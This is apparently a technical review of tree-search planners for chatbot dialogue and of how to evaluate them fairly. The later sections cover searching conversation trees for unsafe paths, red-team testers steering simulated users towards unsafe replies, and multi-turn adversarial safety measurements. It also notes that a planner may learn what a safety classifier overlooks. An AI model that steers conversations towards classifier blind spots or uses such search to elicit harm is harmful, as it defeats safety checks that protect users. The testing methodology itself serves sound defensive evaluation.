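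Only the five candidates are written out as text. If the discount factor γ is 1, the rewards in step 4 add up along a path to the final point's score minus the first point's score, so SCOPE looks for the reply that leads to the highest-scoring final point. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.9, which gives early improvements somewhat more weight.

The transition model learns from recorded conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats between people and language models. An ordinary network would learn to predict the average next point, which may not match any real reply. If half of users say thank you and half complain, for example, the average lies between the two. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two methods that can produce varied predictions: a group of four separately trained networks and a single network that outputs a probability distribution. They did the training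 only once, and it took six to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Both methods predicted the chatbot's replies more accurately than they predicted people's answers. The group of four networks usually predicted the direction of a movement correctly but underestimated its size, probably because each network was still averaging to some extent. It still led to safer conversations than the other method, and the two did about equally well on reply length. A planner only needs to rank the candidates correctly, so it can tolerate errors that affect them all equally.

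Chen and colleagues also prove that the best reply is the same whether the search uses vectors or texts, provided that every conversation has its own vector and the learned transitions and rewards are exact. They accept that these conditions may be impossible to meet in practice, so the case for SCOPE depends on its test results.

### What SCOPE's tests show

In Chen and colleagues' tests on 100 conversation openings, SCOPE achieved higher rewards for both safety and message length with one second of planning than ordinary MCTS did with 70 seconds.

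This comparison is of limited use because both methods ran very few simulations. In 70 seconds, ordinary MCTS had time for about four, at 16.6 seconds each, so it could not try all five candidate replies even once. SCOPE took 0.18 seconds per simulation and ran five or six in one second. That gave it about one simulated future per candidate, so it had hardly any tree to search. The result shows that a rough forecast for every reply is better than a detailed forecast for some of them, but not that SCOPE would beat ordinary MCTS if both could run hundreds of simulations.

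In a further test, Chen and colleagues used 100 openings from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that had no part in training the transition model. The table shows how much each method improved on choosing a candidate at random:

| Method | Length of user's messages (tokens) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no simulation | −72 | 18 |
| Greedy, one simulated exchange | 37 | −11 |
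| SCOPE, 2 seconds | 122 | 29 |
| SCOPE, 3 seconds | 148 | 41 |

For message length, the greedy method without simulation sends the longest candidate, which made users write less than random choice did. SCOPE's advantage in length is well outside the reported margins of error. For safety, its lead over the better greedy method also exceeds the margins, but by less.

A language model, Mistral NeMo, played the user in all these conversations. In the safety test, Llama Guard 2 supplied the vectors, the reward and the final score, so SCOPE may be partly learning what this classifier overlooks. For length, however, Chen and colleagues made a separate check by counting the user's questions. Users asked 3.31 questions per conversation with SCOPE and between 2.95 and 2.99 with the simpler methods, a modest sign of greater engagement.

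The transition model also stayed fixed. It had learned mostly from conversations with Vicuna, an older chatbot, although Llama 3 wrote the candidates in the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest training it further on conversations with the chatbot in use, or on one person's own history with that person's consent. Without such updates, the model would predict the same range of reactions from a teenager and a retired nurse whenever their conversations had the same vector.

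### How many exchanges ahead to search

Searching deeper than about four exchanges did not help SCOPE further, but this may be largely because the test conversations were short. In a conversation of five exchanges, a search four exchanges deep already reaches the end from the second exchange onwards, so searching five deep can change only the choice of the first reply. The discount also reduces the fifth exchange's reward to 66% of its full size.

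Four exchanges is therefore a reasonable first setting for short conversations, but there is no evidence that it is enough for a 40-exchange tutoring session. A deeper search would also rely more on predicted answers, whose errors accumulate. A developer can find a suitable depth by repeating the test with conversations of realistic length and stopping when extra depth no longer improves the outcome. Since deeper simulations take longer, each depth should get the same planning time rather than the same number of simulations.

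### CUP: looking up the user's answer

When the user wants one item from a known list, a program can often work out how the user would answer a question without a language model. CUP, Ling and colleagues' planner, does this during its search by looking up the items' recorded attributes. If it simulates a question about a film's genre for a user who wants a particular comedy, the answer is "comedy", and CUP removes the films that don't match. The language model only proposes the questions, words the one that CUP chooses, and sometimes helps pick the final item.

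The reward gives 1 for the right item and −0.5 for a wrong one, subtracts 0.1 per turn, and adds 0.2 times the expected information gain. Leaving out the information bonus, committing to an item that has probability p of being right is worth

p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6

This is positive when p is above 0.4. CUP may still ask another question at that point if the search estimates that the answer would improve its chances enough to outweigh the delay.

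CUP needed about 2.5 to 2.8 model calls per turn however many simulations it ran. For film recommendations, raising the number of simulations from 10 to 100 increased the planning time from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds per turn. For home products, it rose from 8.9 to 10.2 seconds. Each extra simulation took around a hundredth of a second, so nearly all of the wait came from something else, presumably the model calls. Extra simulations helped most in two of the shopping tasks. In fashion, for example, the success rate was 71.1% with 10 simulations, 83.4% with 50 and 84.0% with 100.

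Ling and colleagues required every method to choose an item within five turns. These are the percentages of conversations in which it chose the right one, using Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero-style search | 49.5 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| CUP, random choice of moves | 53.4 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| CUP, one step ahead | 65.2 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
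| CUP, search without information gain | 72.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| CUP | 82.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |

Looking ahead and measuring information gain both clearly helped. The GDP-Zero-style search did about as well as choosing CUP's moves at random, but it kept no list of the items still possible, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of tracking what the user wants than about how the two searches compare.

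The tests suited CUP's lookup unusually well because a small language model played the user, and its prompt specified which of the offered options matched the target item. Unlike real shoppers, CUP's simulated users never say "I'm not sure", want two things at once or disagree with the catalogue about whether a jacket is formal. CUP therefore probably overestimates how much a question will narrow the list.

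### DPDP: searching only when the fast model is unsure

Many turns have an obvious next move and need no search. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents Dual-Process Dialogue Planning (DPDP), a planner designed to search only on the rest. It is named after the psychological theory that people think in a fast, intuitive way and a slow, deliberate one.

The fast part of DPDP is RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained to give each dialogue act a probability. DPDP subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the gap is above a threshold, it uses the top act immediately, and otherwise it runs MCTS. If the threshold is 0.2 and the top two acts have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.21, the gap is 0.41 and DPDP doesn't search. If the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.33, the gap is 0.03, so it searches. Raising the threshold makes it search more often.

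The fast model also supplies the prior during the search, replacing GDP-Zero's 15 samples at each new state. In the GDP-Zero simulation with the fewest outputs, this change would reduce the number from 27 to 12.

DPDP trains the fast model in two stages. First, a language model scores the turns in example conversations written by people, and the fast model learns more from acts that led to good scores. This limits the harm from poor examples, which ordinary imitation would copy. Second, two language models hold conversations in which MCTS chooses the acts, and the fast model learns from the results. It should therefore need the search less often as training continues.

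He et al. tested DPDP on emotional support, tutoring and price negotiation, with language models playing both speakers and judging progress. They report that it outperformed earlier methods and was more efficient than planners based on MCTS alone.

However, average response time can hide long delays. If the fast model takes 0.1 seconds, a search takes 20 seconds and one turn in five needs a search, the average is 4.1 seconds, but four replies in five are almost instant and the other takes 20 seconds. In emotional support, the long waits may well come just when someone has said something difficult. A firm limit on search time would prevent these waits but weaken the search on the hardest turns.

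The threshold also can't detect confident mistakes. A classifier may give one act a probability of 0.9 in a conversation unlike any it learned from, and DPDP would then skip the search where it might have helped most. A developer can check for this by running the search on a random sample of confident turns and counting how often it chooses a different act.

### DialRouter: searching in advance

DialRouter, a system by Zhang and colleagues, chooses which language model answers each turn without searching during the live conversation. Before deployment, MCTS makes these choices in simulated conversations, with ten simulations per choice, and a small model learns to imitate those choices. The researchers used 750 training conversations for each of three datasets, covering general questions, customer service and medical advice.

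A choice can be hard to imitate because the reasons for it come later in the conversation. DialRouter therefore finds the most similar state in its stored searches and gives the small model the state that came next, as a hint of what may follow. The small model learns how much to rely on this hint. Finding the hint takes about 0.01 seconds.

The table gives the average percentage of the users' requirements that each method met across the three datasets:

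| Method | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| Best other router | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| DialRouter | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Greedy choice with live simulation | 83.9 | 79.7 |
| Live MCTS | 89.8 | 86.5 |

DialRouter kept 47% of live MCTS's improvement over the best single model for Qwen and 45% for Llama. It almost matched greedy choice with live simulation, which is far too slow for normal use. When DialRouter learned from greedy choices instead of search data, its Qwen score fell to 79.8. Removing only the hint about the next state lowered the score to 80.0.

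DialRouter's benefit shrank on unfamiliar subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained it on general conversations that excluded law and finance, then tested it on 66 conversations about those subjects. It kept 20% of live MCTS's improvement with the Qwen models and 29% with the Llama models, compared with 39% and 52% on general conversations. The trained router relies on new conversations resembling its training data because it can't examine a new situation the way a live search can.

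Training in advance can also take running costs into account. With three commercial models, DialRouter met 89.9% of requirements for $0.44 across the whole test set. When the reward also penalised spending, it met 88.7% for $0.09. The cheapest single model, DeepSeek, met 85.1% for $0.04. The cost calculation includes the discount providers give for reusing a stored transcript, which a router loses when it switches models.

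Qwen3-Max simulated the users and scored the conversations in both training and testing, so some of DialRouter's advantage may come from learning that model's preferences.

### Choosing an approach

These approaches need different things in advance and cope differently with change. The delays below come from different machines and tasks, so they are only a rough guide:

| Approach | Planning time per reply | Needed in advance | When the task changes |
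|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | 16 seconds or more | A list of acts and prompts | Rewrite the acts and prompts |
| SCOPE | 1 to 3 seconds, plus writing the candidates | Many recorded conversations | Replace the reward model, and retrain the transition model if users behave differently |
| CUP | 4 to 10 seconds | Items with reliable attributes | Update the list of items |
| DPDP | Almost none, or a full search | Labelled conversations and a fixed list of acts | Label, search and train again |
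| DialRouter | Small, including 0.01 seconds for the hint | Several models, a simulator and a judge | Search and train again |

The time limit rules out most options. A phone agent that must answer within a second needs something like DialRouter, or a fast policy trained as in DPDP with the live search switched off. SCOPE suits text chat where a wait of a few seconds is acceptable. If the chatbot answers by email, the search can take several minutes, and GDP-Zero then has the advantage of needing no training.

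The available data then narrows the choice. A shop with a well-kept catalogue can use CUP from the first day. A company with a million logged chats can train SCOPE's transition model. A company launching a new service has no such logs, but it could start by running a slow search on a few conversations and keep the results as training data. If its simulator is poor, though, the fast model would learn the simulator's mistakes.

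Training a router in advance is worthwhile only if the task stays the same for long enough. Searching 750 simulated conversations to train the router takes about as much computation as searching live in 750 real ones. Leaving aside the computation for the training itself, the router starts to save computation after about 750 conversations, as long as its lower quality is acceptable. A support line with thousands of calls a day reaches that number within hours, but a campaign that changes its message every week has to start again after only 200 conversations if that is its weekly volume.

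Whatever the approach, limiting the search by time, as SCOPE does, is safer than limiting it by number of simulations, because simulations vary so much in how long they take. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ordinary MCTS averaged 16.6 seconds per simulation, with a standard deviation of 11 seconds. MCTS can stop at any point and send its best reply so far, but that reply is of little use if the search has barely begun. If the limit allows fewer simulations than there are candidate replies, and there is no data to train a faster method, greedy selection is the better choice.

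## Checking whether planning improved the conversation

A planner that replies in time may still do no better than the same language model without a search. Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero for this, once with ChatGPT as the judge and once with real people. GDP-Zero did better in both tests, but neither was large enough to be conclusive.

### GDP-Zero's test with ChatGPT as judge

For each of the 154 turns from 20 human conversations, Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT five times whether GDP-Zero's reply or ChatGPT's reply without planning was more persuasive, and took the majority answer. When the two replies were identical, ChatGPT picked the one listed first 95% of the time, so the researchers randomised the order. This stops the bias from favouring either method, but it also makes some judgements random, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

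They also compared each method's replies with the human persuader's original lines. The figures are percentages of comparisons won, averaged over three runs:

| Simulations | Against unplanned ChatGPT | Against the human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.84 |
| 5 | 50.65 | 87.22 |
| 10 | 50.86 | 90.69 |
| 20 | 53.24 | 88.86 |
| 50 | 59.32 | 89.82 |

The win rate over unplanned ChatGPT rises steadily with more simulations, but the win rate over people doesn't, and was only one point higher with 50 simulations than with no search. However, scores were already near 90%, which left little room to improve.

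If the 154 turns are independent, the standard error of 59.32% is about 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 67%. But there were about eight turns per conversation, and turns from the same conversation resemble each other. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the standard error rises to about 5 points and the interval just includes 50%. An improvement at 50 simulations is therefore likely but not established.

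GDP-Zero seemed to help most with reluctant listeners, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 10 simulations and a starting value of 0.25, it won 71% of comparisons after the listener had reacted negatively and 59% after a positive reaction. The two groups together had at most 154 turns, so the standard error of this 12-point gap is at least 7.6 points.

The main weakness of this test is that it scores one reply at a time, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Each comparison started from the original human conversation, regardless of what GDP-Zero had written before. In the dentist example, reply B would probably lose such a test because its advantage appears only after the user answers. The test therefore measures whether search finds replies that look persuasive immediately, and greedy selection might find those too.

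### GDP-Zero's test with people

For the live test, Yu and colleagues recruited American crowdworkers, who each talked to a chatbot and then rated it. GDP-Zero ran 10 simulations per reply. The "plain ChatGPT" chatbot did no search and used the dialogue act with the highest prior. The third chatbot, RAP, chose acts by rules based on expert knowledge, and ChatGPT again supplied the wording.

Forty people rated GDP-Zero, 35 rated ChatGPT and 36 rated RAP. The table shows their average ratings. The last column gives the p-value from an ordinary two-sided t-test comparing GDP-Zero with ChatGPT, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

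| Rating | RAP | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Increased intention to donate (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 | 0.007 |
| Strong argument | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 | 0.07 |
| Convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 | 0.08 |
| Diverse strategy | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.95 | 0.58 |
| Manipulative (lower is better) | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 0.04 |
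| Natural | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 | 0.02 |
| Relevant | 4.64 | 4.31 | 4.59 | 0.10 |
| Coherent | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.42 | 0.04 |

The gap in donation probability between GDP-Zero and ChatGPT is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.09. The true difference could plausibly lie between −0.11 and 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06, a study would need about 610 people per chatbot.

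Yu and colleagues mark six of GDP-Zero's ratings as statistically significant, four of them at the 1% level, but don't say which test they used or which chatbot they compared GDP-Zero with. By the t-tests above, only the increase in donation intention is significant at the 1% level, and three other ratings are significant at the 5% level. With nine ratings, one or two could easily be significant by chance. None of GDP-Zero's advantages over RAP is significant at the 5% level, so there is no clear evidence that search beat a set of expert rules.

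Dropouts may also have biased the comparison. Of 216 respondents, 74 didn't finish, and Yu and colleagues removed 31 more for failing a check question or writing too little. They don't break these losses down by chatbot. If GDP-Zero's 35-second delays drove impatient people away, the 40 left in its group may have been unusually easy to please.

Still, nearly every rating favors GDP-Zero. People found it less manipulative than ChatGPT and also reported more intention to donate, which is a better sign than a higher persuasion score alone.

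### NRPA-GD, a planner without a tree

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, report much larger gains. Their planner, NRPA-GD, adapts a method called nested rollout policy adaptation, which Rosin published in 2011. It keeps one weight for each dialogue act and improves the weights by simulating whole conversations:

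1. The planner simulates a conversation to its end, choosing each act at random but favouring acts with higher weights.
2. A conversation that reaches the goal scores 1, minus 0.001 per turn.
3. The planner keeps the best conversation so far and shifts the weights towards the acts in it.
4. It repeats these steps with the new weights.

This is a level 1 search. A level 2 search runs a complete level 1 search at every iteration and adapts its own weights to the best conversation found.

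If π(a) is the weight of act a, the planner chooses that act with probability

P(a) = e^π(a) / Σ e^π(b)

where the sum runs over all acts b. For each act in the best conversation, the planner lowers every weight by α times that act's own probability, then adds α to the weight of the act used. The step size α controls how fast the weights change.

Suppose α is 1 and there are three acts, each with a weight of 0 and therefore a probability of 1/3. If the best conversation uses a question, the question's weight becomes 0 − 1/3 + 1 = 0.67, and the others fall to −0.33. The question's probability rises from 33% to 58%, and the others fall to 21% each.

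Each act has a single weight for the whole conversation, so the weights don't show when to use it. Only the stored best conversation preserves the order of the acts. If that conversation contains a question followed by a logical appeal, both acts end up with a probability of 42%, and the planner is equally likely to try them in the opposite order.

A more serious concern is that NRPA-GD learns from the best single result, while GDP-Zero averages its results. Suppose the simulated user donates in 30% of conversations whatever the chatbot does. Ten simulations then have a 97% chance of including at least one donation, and NRPA-GD will favour whichever acts happened to come before the quickest donation.

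### How NRPA-GD compared with GDP-Zero and DPDP

Wang and colleagues compared NRPA-GD with GDP-Zero on PersuasionForGood and on ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations. GDP-Zero ran 50 simulations. GPT-3.5 judged each planner's replies against ChatGPT's:

| Planner | Persuasion: win rate | Time per reply | Support: win rate | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | 58.7% | 636 s | 52.0% | 431 s |
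| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 68.6% | 239 s | 63.4% | 287 s |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 77.5% | 1,039 s | 74.5% | 1,033 s |

Another research group measured 58.7% for GDP-Zero, close to the original 59.3%. This is useful confirmation, although both evaluations used the same 154 turns. Level 1 of NRPA-GD did better than GDP-Zero in less time. Its lead on persuasion is about 10 points, with a standard error of 5 or 6 points if the two results are treated as independent, which is promising but uncertain. Level 2 has a clear lead but took 1.6 times as long as GDP-Zero on persuasion and 2.4 times as long on support.

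The budgets weren't equal, and Wang and colleagues don't report enough to correct for the difference precisely. They don't give the number of model calls, and they give the number of iterations per level as ten in one place and five in another, so a level 2 search could involve up to 100 simulated conversations or up to 25. Both planners used GPT-4o-mini in this comparison, but it isn't clear whether the "ChatGPT" replies came from that model or from the older GPT-3.5. If they came from the older model, some of both planners' success is due to the newer one.

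The comparison with DPDP covers three other tests (emotional support, language tutoring and price haggling), in which a language model played the user. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of exchanges, and the last column gives the price the buyer obtained, where 0 is the seller's target and 1 is the buyer's.

| Method | Support | Tutoring | Haggling | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
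| Standard prompting | 77%, 5.1 | 69%, 3.9 | 38%, 6.5 | 0.16 |
| DPDP, trained policy only | 90%, 3.6 | 95%, 2.2 | 74%, 5.0 | 0.41 |
| DPDP, search only | 99%, 2.1 | 97%, 2.5 | 97%, 2.8 | 0.27 |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 100%, 3.9 | 100%, 1.1 | 100%, 3.1 | 0.64 |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 100%, 3.7 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 2.6 | 0.52 |

The two DPDP rows are among the better evidence that search can improve on a trained policy. With search, the buyer made more deals but at worse prices. With the deeper NRPA-GD search, the buyer also reached agreement sooner and paid more, as expected, since the reward counts the deal and the number of turns but not the price.

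The DPDP figures appear to come from its original experiments, so NRPA-GD's lead over DPDP also depends on the two groups' simulators and judges behaving alike. The lead depends on the base model too. With GPT-4o-mini, level 1 of NRPA-GD solved 95% of the support conversations in 5.3 exchanges, a lower success rate and more exchanges than DPDP's search.

The tutoring test left almost nothing to plan, since the average lesson succeeded after 1.03 exchanges. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, finished lessons faster than GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues credit planning for this, but the same model played both tutor and student, so it is at least as likely that Qwen3-0.6B was an easier student.

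They also had people compare 50 conversations from each dataset, but only between level 1 and level 2. Their study therefore has no human evidence that NRPA-GD beats GDP-Zero, DPDP or a model without planning.

Rankings can even reverse when the test changes. In a table of persuasion results, most of them from earlier systems, Liu and colleagues list a 32.8% success rate for GDP-Zero and 46.8% for standard prompting. They don't name the model behind either figure, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it shows that a judge's preference for a method's single replies doesn't guarantee more successful conversations.

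### The comparisons a fair test needs

The baseline should be the same model without planning, given the same moves and instructions as the planner. If only the planner gets better descriptions of the moves, the measured benefit of search will include the benefit of a better prompt. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), people preferred a chatbot with richer descriptions of persuasive strategies to one with a simpler set in 72.5% of comparisons, and neither chatbot used search.

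Comparing the planner with greedy selection, which picks the highest-scoring of the same moves without looking ahead, shows whether lookahead helps beyond scoring. The tests of GDP-Zero and NRPA-GD lack this comparison. Chen and colleagues include it for SCOPE, as do Zhang and colleagues for DialRouter.

A planner may beat greedy selection because it uses more computation. Comparing it with best-of-n, which writes n replies, scores each one and sends the best, can reveal this. For a fair comparison, n should be large enough that best-of-n uses as many model calls as the search. With ten simulations, GDP-Zero needs at least 268 outputs. A best-of-n version could write a reply, simulate one answer and ask the donation question ten times, which takes 12 outputs per candidate, so n should be about 22.

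Best-of-n can also be applied to whole conversations. The planner would simulate n separate conversations and send the first reply from the best one. *TSR* (2026), which is about search during agent training, treats this version of best-of-n as a flat search that branches only at the start. A tree search should do better if using earlier simulations to guide later ones helps.

Call counts are only a rough measure of computation, because a one-word label takes less to generate than a paragraph. A good test would also report tokens and waiting time. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) applies the same principle to evaluating chatbots by giving two methods the same number of scoring calls. One method uses them on more cases, and the other uses them to simulate cases further ahead. By most measures, two to four simulated user turns worked best.

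None of the papers on the dialogue planners described so far appears to report a comparison with best-of-n sampling that uses the same number of model calls. The closest is Ling and colleagues' comparison of CUP's full search with a version that looks one step ahead, since the two versions probably made a similar number of calls.

The main alternative to searching during the conversation is a trained policy, so the comparison should include the resources used to train it. The test should also use a different simulator from the one used in the search, for the reasons given earlier about agreeable simulated users. The simulated users must also be hard enough to persuade. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a strategic method raised persuasion success from 19.5% to 37.4% with the demanding listeners in the paper's own benchmark. On an easier benchmark, the same method raised it from 99.3% to 100%,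 and that result alone would suggest that strategy hardly matters.

The table shows which of these comparisons four studies include:

| Planner | No planning | Greedy selection | Best-of-n, equal calls | Trained policy | Different simulator | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| NRPA-GD | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| SCOPE | Random choice | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
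| DialRouter | Single models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests with real users can be much larger than GDP-Zero's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, the charity in GDP-Zero's test.

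The same research shows why a test should control the length and speed of replies. AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for expert debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its 4.1-point advantage over coached debaters disappeared. A planner could likewise win just because it writes longer replies. Its delay could also count against it, so one version of the unplanned chatbot should wait as long as the planner does. A second version should reply at once, because the planner would replace that version in practice.

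### Whether stronger models still need a search

GDP-Zero's published tests used a model from 2023. Current reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they may already consider how the user will react. If so, an outside search would repeat that work and use more compute. Li and colleagues found that search helped GPT-4o much less than GPT-3.5, which supports this possibility.

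The best recent evidence for this objection comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 with and without planners in 100 simulated conversations per task. In the charity task, GPT-5.5 obtained a lasting commitment to donate in 45% of conversations when it replied directly, 43% with PPDPP, a small trained planner, and 45% with DialogXpert, which learns to choose among acts that a language model proposes. The planners also made little difference in emotional support and haggling. But neither planner uses tree search, and a small planner may limit a strong model by choosing its strategy.

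Other studies suggest that more reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better conversational strategy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 720 negotiations by GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 but didn't change how the two sides divided the gains. In *ProactiveEval* (2025), reasoning models were better than other models at planning what a conversation should achieve, but no better at steering it there.

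There is also some evidence that reasoning models don't look far ahead. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people. Their results depended on how many options they considered, and search depth explained nothing further. An outside search might therefore help, but results from a board game are weak evidence about conversation.

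An outside search also needs an accurate model of what follows each move. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), deeper search in a small text game used far more tokens, but its average return stayed negative. Lookahead produced positive returns only when the planner could also use relevant facts. A stronger model might therefore make search more useful because it simulates users more accurately, but it would also make unplanned replies harder to beat.

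None of these studies compares a reasoning model with the same model plus tree search, using equal compute and real people, so the objection remains unresolved. A direct test would need at least three versions of one chatbot: one with little reasoning, one with little reasoning plus a search, and one that uses the search's token budget for longer reasoning. Until then, a developer should treat a strong model with a good prompt as the default, and add search only if it performs better on the developer's own task.

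## Reading what the search says about a harmless-looking opening

A search can be useful even to a developer who doesn't use it to plan live replies. When the search ends, each early move has a value based on conversations that ran several turns past it. If the reward measures safety, two openings that a classifier rates as equally harmless can have different values, because one leads to unsafe conversations more often.

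### How later harm reaches an early turn

Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to sleep better before exams. Reply C suggests a fixed bedtime. Reply D suggests the same and adds that some people take sleeping tablets. Neither reply is harmful, so a safety judge gives both a reward of 0. After D, though, the teenager is more likely to ask about tablets, and in 12% of continuations the chatbot gives unsafe advice about them in the third exchange, which earns −1. After C, this happens in only 2% of continuations. (The numbers are invented.)

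Backpropagation carries each result back up the tree, so this difference reaches the opening replies. In a simulation that ends with the unsafe advice, the reply in the third exchange gets −1. With γ at 0.9, the reply before it gets −0.9 and the opening reply gets −0.81. Over many simulations, D's value averages 0.12 × −0.81, or about −0.10, and C's averages about −0.02, whereas greedy selection would score both replies 0.

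A short search often misses a difference like this. With ten simulations of each reply, there is a 23% chance that none of them produces unsafe advice, which leaves both values at 0. It takes about 50 simulations of each reply for the gap between the two averages to reach twice its standard error. GDP-Zero's live test ran ten simulations in total. Rare harm is therefore very hard to detect during a live conversation, and a developer who wants to measure it should do the search offline, where it can run overnight.

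The value of an opening also depends on how the chatbot handles the rest of the conversation. If a planner keeps choosing the chatbot's replies, the chatbot can answer the question about tablets safely, and D is nearly as good as C. If the chatbot answers without a planner, the 12% figure still applies. A developer should therefore simulate the later replies with the system that will write them.

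In Chen and colleagues' vaping example, the harmful content that lookahead predicts comes from the simulated user, who moves from vapes to drugs because the two subjects are close in meaning. Chen and colleagues don't measure how often real users make the same move. If they rarely do, the low value is a false alarm. Some users who do bring up drugs may also want help with a drug problem, and a planner that avoids the subject would fail them.

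### Who chooses which turns

A chatbot's planner chooses its replies and averages over what the user might say, whereas a safety tester chooses the user's messages and averages over what the chatbot might reply.

Let h be the conversation so far, u the next user message and a the chatbot's reply to it. With ordinary users, the risk is

R(h) = Σ P(u | h) × Σ P(a | h, u) × R(h, u, a)

The outer sum runs over the user's possible messages and the inner sum over the chatbot's possible replies. When the conversation ends, R is 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was not. The tester replaces the outer average with a maximum:

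R*(h) = max over u of Σ P(a | h, u) × R*(h, u, a)

This change can make an enormous difference. Suppose a conversation has two exchanges, so the user and the chatbot send two messages each, and every message has three equally likely versions. There are 3⁴, or 81, possible paths. If exactly one of them is unsafe, the risk depends on who chooses:

| Who chooses | Risk |
|---|---|
| No one (all four messages are random) | 1/81, or 1.2% |
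| A tester chooses the user's two messages | 1/9, or 11% |
| A tester also chooses which of the chatbot's replies to continue from | 100% |
| A planner chooses the chatbot's two replies | 0% |

A tester can't write the chatbot's replies, but she can repeat a simulated conversation until the chatbot gives the replies she wants. If each attempt has a 1 in 9 chance of success, 20 attempts have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. A search that can continue from any reply it has seen does this automatically, so its estimate of the risk climbs towards 100%. A high value from such a search shows that an unsafe path exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary users will take that path.

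The estimate also depends on when the search stops, because the running average starts near 1.2% in this example and rises as more simulations follow the unsafe path. Two testers who run different numbers of simulations could report very different risks for the same opening. A more stable method is to use the search only to find the path, then send the same user messages to the chatbot a few hundred times and measure the share of replies that are unsafe. In this example, that share would be near 11%.

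A low value is weak evidence of safety. Until the search finds its first unsafe outcome, every option has a value of 0, so the results can't guide the search. If one path in 81 is unsafe, 20 random simulations will miss it 78% of the time. A judge that gives partial scores to nearly unsafe replies can guide the search sooner, but it may also lead it towards replies the judge scores wrongly.

### Estimating how likely the unsafe path is

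Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have the same problem. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a simulation can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road so late that no driver could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore used MCTS to look for the most likely failures of a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the reward, which combines the likelihood of each step with whether the path ends in failure.

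A developer could search conversations in the same way. Suppose two openings can each lead to an unsafe reply if the user sends two particular messages. After one opening, ordinary users send those messages with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, so 1 conversation in 100 follows the path. After the other, each message has a probability of 0.001, so 1 conversation in a million does. A search that maximises harm alone would rate the two openings the same. If the reward for each user message is the logarithm of its probability, the paths score −4.6 and −13.8, and the search prefers the likelier one. (Logarithms are convenient because probabilities multiply along a path, whereas rewards add up.)

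The probabilities are the weak point. A developer can estimate them from logs of real conversations or from a user simulator, but simulators differ from real users in ways that could easily change a probability tenfold. Such estimates can separate 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, but probably not from 1 in 300.

Weighting by ordinary users' behaviour is a mistake when assessing deliberate misuse, because someone who wants harmful material will look for a path that leads to it, even if ordinary users would almost never take it, and may tell others about it. A developer therefore needs the probability under ordinary use to decide how the chatbot should treat everyone who starts a conversation this way, and the tester's maximum to decide which faults to repair.

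Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which the new collision system failed but the existing one did not. A similar comparison between two versions of a chatbot would show which unsafe paths an update introduced and leave out those on which both versions fail.

### How safety changes over a long conversation

Salmani and Lewis (2026) report the most direct measurements of a conversation tree in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They sampled two continuations at every turn and kept them all, rather than using MCTS. Each tree began with a harmful request. The assistant wrote two replies, a model playing a persistent user wrote two follow-ups to each, and the branching continued for 11 messages after the request, six of them from the assistant. This gave 2¹¹, or 2,048, paths per tree.

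They built ten trees for each combination of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two requests. One request sought specialised medical advice, and the other sought dangerous information about weapons. Because a full tree doubles with every message, they studied longer conversations by following single paths for 101 messages, of which the assistant wrote 51. They ran 2,500 of these for each combination. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply. The table gives the percentage it labelled safe:

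| Model and request | First reply | After 11 messages | After 101 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
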